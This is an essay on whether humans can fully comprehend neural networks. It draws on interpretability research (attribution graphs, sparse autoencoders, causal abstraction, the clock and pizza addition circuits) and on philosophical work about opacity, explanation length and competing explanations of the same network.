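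Huh and colleagues mainly measured how much vision models and language models agree about which items are similar, using a collection of pictures with captions. For each picture, they identified the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, called its neighbors. They did the same for each caption with a language model. The score is the proportion of neighbors that the two models have in common, so it would be 1 if they always agreed. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this showed strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

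Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić challenged the hypothesis in 2026. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the three researchers corrected similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement. After the correction, models were still similar in which items they represent as close neighbors. The researchers call their more modest view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Similarly, two people drawing a town from memory might agree on which shops stand side by side but not on where the districts lie relative to one another.

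Agreement about neighbors is probably more useful than agreement about longer distances for judging whether two systems share concepts. Having the concept of a dog is largely a matter of grouping dogs together, and two systems can both do that while placing dogs at different distances from bread. So the Aristotelian finding weakens the case for shared concepts less than it might seem to.

The second half of the shortcut is much weaker. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction even if humans have no adequate concept for it. If every strong chess program developed the same idea about pawns, this would suggest that the idea was useful, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether a grandmaster could learn it. Agreement between today's vision and language models is also weak evidence about what any mind would converge on, because the models learned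 from photographs humans took and captions humans wrote.

Convergence also gives researchers a better reason to study an unexplained pattern. If ten independently trained networks contain the same pattern, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### What would count as an alien concept

People can refute the claim that a particular concept is alien to humans by learning it. There is no equally simple way to confirm the claim, because whenever an attempt to teach the concept fails, a better teacher might have succeeded. Nor can anyone show that human ways of forming concepts don't connect at all with a pattern a network computes, as McGinn tried to show for consciousness, because each step of the computation is arithmetic that humans understand.

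This also makes it doubtful that a concept could be alien for any reason except its length. If every step is intelligible, perhaps anyone with enough patience could understand the whole. But people can follow a definition without having the concept. A person blind from birth can learn which wavelengths count as red, what people associate with the color and which fruits turn red when they ripen. She can use all this to make correct predictions, but she still seems to be missing something. To be alien in the sense that matters for comprehending AI, a concept would have to be further out of reach than red is for her, so that even people who knew its definition couldn't apply it to new cases.

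The AlphaZero study suggests a way to look for concepts that humans cannot form, which is to keep the concepts that would have counted as failures in its last phase. Researchers would start with a pattern that recurs in several independently trained networks and changes their behavior when altered. To rule out noise, they would show that a student network could learn the pattern from, say, fifty examples. Then they would give human experts the same fifty examples, the full definition, software to help with the arithmetic, and no time limit.

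If the experts improved steadily, even slowly, the concept would be difficult but not alien. But if they never did better than chance on new examples, even when taught in different ways, and the concept's definition was short enough to read in a day, that would be strong evidence, though not proof, that a network was using a concept humans can't form. Neither the work on AlphaZero nor the work on neologisms tested for this.

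## Explanations too long for a human to follow

An expert could read the definition in that experiment in a day, but a complete account of a large model is far longer. Someone who read one weight per second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to finish a model with a trillion weights. That reader could follow every step of the computation, since each is a simple operation on numbers, and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

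Unlimited time wouldn't solve this problem. Even if a reader had the 31,700 years needed to read every weight, she would forget the first ones long before she reached the last. To apply an explanation to new cases, she has to keep enough of it in mind at once.

### Length and error

Computer scientists use *Kolmogorov complexity* to measure how far a description can be shortened. The complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million digits that repeat 01 have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Such a string is called *incompressible*, because any program that prints it has to contain it in some form.

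K(x) is an awkward measure of how hard a network is to understand. A model's weights are the output of a training program run on a huge collection of text. If the run is repeatable, the text and the program together describe the weights completely. The program may be only a few thousand lines long, but reading it would explain none of the model's answers. K(x) can also make a network look harder to understand than it is. Replacing the last few digits of every weight with random ones would enormously increase the complexity of the weights but might hardly change the answers.

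A better measure is the length of the shortest account that a person can use. People can usually shorten an account by tolerating some error. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares this to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full page. He proposes choosing the account that minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀

Here yᵢᵒ is the original network's output for case i, yᵢᵃ is the simpler account's output, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The term ‖θᵃ‖₀ counts the nonzero numbers in the account, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

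Suppose a toy version of SmartCredit scores people only on their number of late payments, from zero to nine. It starts at 700 and subtracts 20 points for each one, except that people with exactly four late payments get 550 instead of 620. The table compares four explanations of this model.

| Account | Numbers used | Total error | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 100 | Cost at λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
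| Everyone scores 590 | 1 | 530 | 540 | 630 | 1,030 |
| 700, minus 20 per late payment | 2 | 70 | 90 | 270 | 1,070 |
| The same, but 550 for four late payments | 4 | 0 | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| A list of all ten scores | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

When λ, the penalty on length, is small, the account with the exception is best under the formula. At λ = 100 the simple rule is best, and at λ = 500 the best account is that everyone scores 590. If Lucie has four late payments, the simple rule is wrong about her, though it is right about nine cases in ten. The formula also compares only outputs, so an account could match all of them and still get the network's steps wrong.

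Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to stop experts from explaining why a network gives its outputs. He separates this from the question of how training produced the weights, which depends on the order of the training examples. He tests his claim by taking a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree, and adding, one at a time, properties that might make it hard to understand. A small model remains understandable with continuous values, nonlinear steps or hidden variables that have no fixed meaning, but a model with a million nested if-else statements does not. Someone can explain why a program rated a short film review as positive by saying that eight favorable words outweighed four unfavorable ones, but could not explain the rating this way if thousands of words mattered. Pruning is only a partial solution, because even methods that remove 19 of every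 20 weights with little loss of performance leave 50,000 in a network that had a million.

The number of weights can't be quite the right measure, though. A million if-else statements that label each of the first million numbers "even" or "odd" are easy to understand once someone notices the rule. Søgaard also hypothesizes that no small model is opaque in this way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* poses a problem for this hypothesis, because it concerns small networks, trained on multiplication rather than addition, that baffled people until they tried the right frequencies. He could reply that such networks still have far too many weights to read, but they had just as many after people came to understand them.

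### Checking a proof and grasping it

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she can't know them all. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand so many fast calculations. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea to language models, and leaves open how much of the obstacle is physical and how much is just cost.

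It is hard to say which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the same simulation can be described coarsely as one computation or finely as billions of additions. A scientist can know all the elements if they are large, but she probably does not need to know each one if they are single additions. SmartCredit can likewise be described as ten layers or as 150,000 connections.

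Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. The example also shows that a process whose description is too long to follow in one vocabulary can have a short description in another, since a person who knows the water's temperature can predict a good deal about it without following each molecule.

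Philosophers had a related argument about the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their strategy is easy to follow:

1. Suppose some maps need a fifth color, and take the smallest of them.
2. Every such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list.
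3. For each arrangement on the list, if four colors are enough for a smaller map without it, they are also enough for the whole map.
4. The smallest map that needs a fifth color therefore doesn't need one, so there is no such map.

Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem used a list of 1,482 arrangements, which people couldn't work through by hand. Appel and Haken acknowledged that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

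In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof was of a new kind because it wasn't *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians could not definitively check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every case, using a computer to do it. Teller seems right about checking. Mathematicians have since written the proof in a formal language and had a program verify each step, which is more reliable than checking by hand.

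Checking every case is still different from understanding why the four color theorem is true. In March 2026, six researchers posted a new proof with 8,202 arrangements, compared with 633 in a proof from 1997. The new proof yields a faster way to color maps. For a map with n regions, the number of steps grows roughly as n log n instead of n², so a map with a million regions needs on the order of 20 million steps rather than a trillion. The longer proof also revealed structure that the shorter ones had missed. Yet Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer. He doesn't feel that he knows why four colors are enough, and he is looking for a simpler explanation.

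A program could similarly confirm that a million-page account of SmartCredit matches the network at every step, and nobody would understand SmartCredit any better. The four-color proof is long only because of its cases, and anyone can grasp its strategy in a few minutes. This suggests that a network whose behavior followed a short strategy with a long list of cases might be much easier to understand than one with the list alone.

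### The argument from irreducible length

The case against full comprehension goes like this:

1. To comprehend an AI system fully, a person has to grasp an account that is faithful to all the internal reasons that matter.
2. There is a limit to how long an account any person can grasp, even with notes.
3. For some AI systems, every sufficiently faithful account is longer than that limit.
4. Therefore no person can fully comprehend those systems.

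The argument is valid, and there is certainly some limit to the length of explanation a person can follow. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would read about 2.2 billion words, and would grasp only a fraction of them as a whole. The conclusion therefore depends on whether some systems have no faithful explanation shorter than the limit.

Researchers who can't find a short explanation of a network are unlikely to be able to prove that none exists, at least in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is some length L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's shortest program is longer than L.

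Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to get the limit from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is a physical constant. A brain with power P can therefore erase at most this many bits in a time Δt:

B ≈ P Δt / (k_B T ln 2)

Li then postulates that no mind can take a single step of thought with a Kolmogorov complexity above its B. An AI system with more power could grasp in one step what people experience only as an opaque process. Li's main example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake. People could check that it worked but, according to Li, could never know why. Li concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best possible, its interpretability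 to humans "must strictly decrease".

B is far too high to explain why people can't take in a large model. A human brain runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, which gives a B of about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If B were the limit on human thought, a person could take in about 400 million such models every second. People can't, so something about how brains work must limit them to a level far below the physical limit.

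Landauer's principle concerns how many bits a process erases, which can be very different from the length of the shortest program for it, since a ten-line program can run for years. Li allows a mind to reach a distant conclusion through a chain of steps that are each small enough. A network's computation is already such a chain, made up of additions and multiplications, but there are too many for a human to follow, and B does not limit the length of a chain. The network that learned to add modulo 113 is a counterexample to the prediction that interpretability must decrease, since it became easier to understand as its accuracy on new sums rose.

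Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion from Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. Wolfram thinks machine learning succeeds by using such processes, and that nobody should expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained network does.

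Irreducibility makes prediction slow, but it doesn't always prevent understanding. Someone who understands long division still has to do the division to find the hundredth digit. Humans couldn't understand a network that had no method, only a vast number of steps that happen to work. Wolfram may be right that some networks are like this, but his general argument doesn't show that any particular one is.

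### Whether a network that generalizes must be compressible

A natural reply to Wolfram is that a network able to handle cases it has never seen can't simply have memorized its training data, so it must have found regularities, which make short descriptions possible.

Learning theory offers some support. Suppose someone fixes a language for describing rules before she sees any data, then draws m examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that she can describe in L bits satisfies

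error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, with δ at 1 percent, the last term is about 0.06. A rule that makes no mistakes on the examples will therefore probably be wrong on at most 6 percent of new cases. If the rule is a trillion weights long, the same number of examples gives no guarantee about its error rate on new cases.

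The formula shows that short rules which fit the data generalize, but the reply depends on the converse, that whatever generalizes has a short description, which isn't always true. A program could store a million labeled photographs and give each new photograph the label of its closest match. It might label new photographs quite well, although its description would be about as long as the stored collection.

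A network that memorized its 3,831 training sums in modular addition would have to store about 26,000 bits of answers, while the method that gets every sum right fits in a few lines. Language is different because no rule tells a model that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model that can name the world's capitals, rivers and film stars has to store a great many facts that don't follow from one another. If it learned from 60 terabytes of text and its weights take up two terabytes, it has compressed the text thirtyfold, but the weights are still as long as two million books.

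So a network that generalizes may be very compressible and still have a description much too long for anyone to read. But most of those two million books have nothing to do with any given answer. An explanation of why the model answered "Austin" can leave out what it learned about Peru. Length is a much more serious obstacle to understanding everything a model does than to understanding one answer, if only a few of the model's parts contributed to that answer, which researchers can measure.

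### How much researchers have managed to explain

Attribution graphs provide the best measurements of how long an explanation of a single answer has to be. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active while a model produced one token, with links that show how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one using a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model.

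Only around a hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore prune the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of its nodes (the features and the other endpoints of links) while losing only 20 percent of the behavior that the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, too many to take in at once, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes.

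Each of these steps makes the explanation shorter but less accurate. For example, the usual short account of the Dallas example leaves out a shortcut that the model uses alongside the route through Texas. The graph also doesn't explain why the model's attention components focused on some parts of the text and not others.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is a rough guide, because the prompts weren't a random sample and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying. The failures are also hard to interpret. For example, the researchers found signs that Haiku had planned its rhymes in about half of the poems they examined.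 In the other half, either Haiku hadn't made a plan or their tools missed it.

A stricter test is to run the stand-in by itself and see whether it behaves like the original. Ameisen and colleagues' best stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model on 50 percent of prompts. They excluded tokens that were very easy for the model to predict, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text.

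Sparse autoencoders leave gaps of a similar size. The features that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. To measure how such a gap affects performance, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations at one layer. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a modest share of unexplained variance can therefore contain much of what makes a model good. The reconstruction scores of the Natural Language Autoencoders of 2026 don't measure the share of prompts that researchers can explain, so they don't improve on the figure of one in four.

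Collecting more features may never close the whole gap. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that most features might be extremely rare, and that researchers may never be able to resolve them without a breakthrough. He calls these features the dark matter of interpretability. The problem would then be one of length, since each feature might be easy to understand but there would be far too many to find.

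### Making circuits small, and finding them

Researchers could also train models that have shorter explanations to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

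One of these circuits closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, as the language requires. An early layer uses two neurons, one to detect a quotation mark and another to register whether it is single or double. Later, an attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow the whole circuit in a few minutes and predict the effect of removing any part.

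This partly supports Wolfram's suspicion that understandable networks must be less powerful. At a fixed size, models with sparser weights were worse at predicting text. But larger sparse models were both more capable and more interpretable, so the tradeoff between the two isn't fixed. The researchers found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number compared with commercial models.

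An ordinary network may contain a small circuit that nobody can find. A network with 60 neurons has 2⁶⁰ possible sets of neurons, and a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 37 years to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a cleverer search could avoid testing every set. They defined many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons, such as finding the smallest part of a network that still gives the original output. Many versions are *intractable*, which means that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Several versions remain intractable even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

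These proofs are about the worst case, which may be a network that nobody would ever train. Deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be true is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely use programs that do it for formulas with many thousands of variables, because the formulas that come up in practice have structure the programs can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

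Their results concern how hard it is to find a circuit. Taking years to find a ten-neuron circuit doesn't make it harder to understand. Similarly, the four-color problem stayed open for 124 years, but that didn't make the strategy of the eventual proof hard to follow.

### Schwartz and Golubeva on human limits

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks people should give up on understanding AI in human terms. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) compares the 100 trillion synapses of a human brain with the 540 billion weights of PaLM, a Google language model. The brains of humans and their ancestors took 10 million years to triple in size, while language models had been growing about tenfold each year. He expected the models to overtake people within a few years and get as far ahead of them as people are of cats, so that people could no more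 understand the models than a cat could learn calculus.

Schwartz's example from physics is more persuasive than the one about cats. Physicists can try to identify a top quark from the particles it decays into by looking for signs they understand, such as evidence of a W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but it always outperforms those quantities alone, and Schwartz thinks its power comes from this extra performance. He predicts that the gap between what people can interpret and what a network can do will only grow.

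Anna Golubeva, a physicist who works on interpretability, replied to Schwartz within weeks in *On interpretability in AI* (2022). She objects that synapses and weights aren't comparable units, since a single synapse may do as much as a small network. She adds that a model's abilities depend on its data as well as its size, and that AI systems don't evolve independently of people. Schwartz asks why anyone should expect machines to explain themselves to us, and Golubeva answers, "Because we build these machines." Engineers can aim for this ability as they aim for other useful properties.

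Golubeva is right about the comparison with evolution. People studying a network can write notes, use software and retrain it to have fewer connections, none of which a cat can do to understand a human brain. The sparse models of 2025 are a small example of the engineering she had in mind. But being able to build a system doesn't guarantee that people can make it understandable without losing performance, and the sparse models did lose some. Her doubts in 2022 about whether language models could write a coherent scientific paper now look outdated, but her case for interpretability didn't depend on them.

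The experiment with GPT-4 supports Schwartz's point about top quarks, because the model performed much worse without the part that an autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, but it doesn't support his prediction that the gap must grow. The extra performance of his particle network might come from something no human could grasp, or from thousands of small corrections, each as ordinary as the exception for people with four late payments. In the second case, a physicist could understand any correction she looked up, but there would be too many for her to know them all.

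Golubeva also gives an example of how useful it can be to understand a small part of a system. A network that classified X-rays did well on images from one laboratory and badly on images from another. Researchers discovered that it relied largely on the laboratory's markings at the edges of the images. This reason fits in one sentence, and the researchers could see that it was a bad one without understanding the rest of the network.

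### Understanding shared among people

Many people could divide the work of reading a trillion weights. If about 139,000 people each read one weight per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would finish in a year. Mathematicians already divide long proofs among themselves. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of a part of algebra, fills many thousands of pages by about a hundred authors.

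Humphreys thinks that computer simulations differ from work of this kind, because even a group can't follow all the calculations. That is true of the individual calculations, but a group may still be able to follow a higher-level account in which each member understands one part. If five specialists can together work out what would have happened to Lucie with two fewer late payments, and can tell when their account doesn't apply, it seems fair to say that humans comprehend why she got her score, even though no single person does.

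This works only if the system divides into parts that don't interact much. Suppose SmartCredit penalizes late payments only for people on certain streets. The specialists on payments and addresses might each explain their own part correctly without knowing why Lucie scored 550. The 139,000 readers form nearly 10 billion pairs, too many for every pair to discuss how their parts combine. They would need an overview short enough for at least one person to grasp, like the strategy of the four-color proof.

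### Explanations written by another AI system

An AI system might do the reading instead. Suppose it examined SmartCredit, found a short method that nobody had noticed, and explained it clearly in one page. A person who read the page, tested it and could apply it to new applicants would comprehend SmartCredit, just as a student comprehends a theorem that someone else proved.

The case would be different if the AI system kept a million-page account and answered questions from it. The bank could ask why Lucie scored 550, then ask about the next applicant, and get a correct answer each time. Each answer would give the staff a true belief about a particular reason, but they would be no better at predicting the next applicant's score themselves. Teller's reply to Tymoczko doesn't help here. A computer can check 1,482 cases for a mathematician because she needs only the result, but grasping an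 explanation is an ability, and she doesn't acquire it when something else has it.

The line between these two situations isn't sharp, since people also rely on notes and software for things they understand perfectly well. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, and it seems right to treat AI explainers the same way. An engineer who knows which questions to ask, and can tell when an answer doesn't fit with the others, understands more than one who copies the answers into a report.

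An AI system that writes summaries also has to choose which errors to accept. If it described the toy version of SmartCredit as "700, minus 20 per late payment", the summary would be short, clear and right nine times out of ten, but a reader could not tell from the summary alone that it left out people like Lucie. To find out, the reader would have to use it to predict scores for applicants whom someone else had chosen, then compare those predictions with the network's output. The reader would predict 620 for Lucie, see that the network gave her 550, and know that the summary was missing something.

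## Several explanations that fit the same network

Comparing a summary's predictions with a network's outputs can show that the summary is wrong, but it doesn't help us choose between two explanations that predict every output correctly and describe different steps. Suppose one engineer explains Lucie's score by her late payments and another by her address, and neither explanation ever fails a test. Either the tests are too weak, or there is no fact about which of the two SmartCredit used. If there is no such fact, even the cleverest person couldn't fully comprehend SmartCredit, because it would have no definite reasons to comprehend.

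Explanations can also differ without contradicting each other. Two networks may give the same answers by different methods, so each needs its own explanation. One network may have both a rough explanation and a detailed one, just as "she traveled by train" and "she took the 8:15 to Leeds" can both be true. The worrying case is a single network with two equally detailed explanations that can't both be true.

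### A clock and a pizza

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds by turning a pointer around a dial. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. The researchers call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places numbers around a dial, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers it is adding.

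On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 5 and the point halfway between 2 and 6 both lie on the line from the center to 4. The sum 10 + 10 also equals 8 on a clock, because 20 wraps around to 8. Its halfway point is 10 itself, which lies on the same line extended through the center. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its halfway point on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by finding the line closest to the halfway point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

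For a candidate answer c, the scores on one dial are

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the center. It makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are, as the table shows for a 12-hour dial.

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
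| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line and gives no information about the sum. Real pizza networks get around this by using several dials.

Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell the methods apart. In one of their networks, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. When they reduced this network to a single dial, the pizza formula accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. They also slightly changed the network's representation of each number. If a network uses only the halfway point, the same small change to either number should have the same effect. The effects were almost identical in this network but differed in a clock network.

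The pizza network's simplified form of attention made it hard to multiply one input by another, which the clock method requires. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values.

Two networks can agree on every sum and have different reasons for their answers. This doesn't prevent comprehension, because evidence from inside each network showed which method it used. But an explanation can account for 75 percent of the variation in a network's scores and still describe a method the network doesn't use. Researchers may not always need to work out both methods to notice a difference, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

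### Swapping activations between inputs

To choose between two explanations of one network, researchers need to test whether a proposed algorithm matches its steps. One of the most exact tests comes from the theory of **causal abstraction**, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a complicated system. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the test would go like this:

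1. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables. The city determines the state, and the state determines the capital.
2. She chooses a map from the network's activations to these variables. For example, she might propose that a certain group of activations in the tenth layer holds the state.
3. She runs the model on the same question about Oakland, and copies that group of activations into the run about Dallas.
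4. She works out what the algorithm would do after the same swap. With its state variable set to California, it would output Sacramento.
5. She checks whether the model also answers "Sacramento", and repeats the test with many pairs of cities.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree, so a perfect match scores 1. Unlike a probe, this test shows whether the model uses the information. It also makes the model misrepresent Dallas as a city in California, the kind of error that Harding requires of a representation.

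Often no single group of neurons holds a variable, because many neurons share the work. The researcher then needs a reversible function φ that rewrites the activations h in a form where the variable has entries of its own. She swaps those entries and converts the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_Dallas), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_Oakland))

The function φ can leave the activations as they are, rotate them onto new axes, or transform them in much more complicated ways. How complicated φ is allowed to be matters a great deal.

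### Counting explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits within the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

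They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where swapping activations would give perfect results. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

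Many of these explanations don't really conflict. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts activations above 0.5 as high will read the neuron as OR, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will read it as AND. Both readings are correct but incomplete, because the neuron counts how many inputs are 1. Explanations that identify different circuits can also both be correct if each circuit can do the job alone, just as a plane may be able to fly on either of its two engines.

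The 159 results from swapping are harder to dismiss, because they include perfect matches for two algorithms with different intermediate steps. But XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can receive far more varied inputs, which should rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. That is fair, especially since their counts grew with network size.

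### A map that fits any algorithm

More inputs won't help if researchers can use any map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, even an endless one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
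- At every layer, some choice of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The first condition holds for text, and the second and third seem to hold approximately for language models. The proof covers only swaps between activations that real inputs can produce, but these are the swaps researchers normally make.

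No two inputs produce the same activations, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to recognize the input, look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and convert any swapped value into activations that lead to the required output. Because the map itself then carries out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network performs the task.

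Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. For the map, they trained another neural network to make the swaps succeed. This map reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simpler map, which could only rotate the activations, came close to perfect accuracy only after the largest model had learned the task.

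Philosophers had already found a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that if any mapping from physical states to program states counts as running the program, then a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also go through the right steps from states it never entered. Swapping activations in a network tests for something like this. But the results on random models show that even passing such a test is little evidence that the network runs the program if the mapping is flexible enough.

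### Limiting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, because they can't work as a lookup table for every possible input.

Whether allowing only linear maps also excludes correct explanations depends on how networks store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a large pretrained language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables nonlinearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information nonlinearly. The Othello network also seemed to, until Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked well if it classified tiles by whether they belonged to the current player rather than by whether they were black.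 Linear maps therefore seem a reasonable first choice for language models, but a researcher who allows nothing else could miss a real step in the computation.

Another possibility is to count the map as part of the explanation and penalize its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest a formula that could do this. They call an explanation E hard to vary, following Deutsch, if no small edit to it would increase

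hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here P(data | E) is the probability of the researchers' observations given explanation E, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. A map that amounts to a giant lookup table would fit the data perfectly but have a very high k(E).

The formula still depends on how researchers measure complexity. They could count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. A preference for simplicity can reasonably rule out the absurd maps, but it's a much less convincing way to choose between two short explanations.

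### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of whether simple maps are enough, because they rebuild activations only by adding patterns together. In the toy network, an autoencoder could split activations of (2, 1, 1) into one part cat (1, 1, 0) and one part chair (1, 0, 1), or into one part bread (0, 1, 1) and two parts of a pattern of the first neuron alone (1, 0, 0). Both splits use two patterns, so an autoencoder that limits only the number of patterns in use would score them equally.

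In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random numbers with which training began. For one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders that penalize the total strength of the features were more consistent than those that limit the number in use. They concluded that researchers should treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

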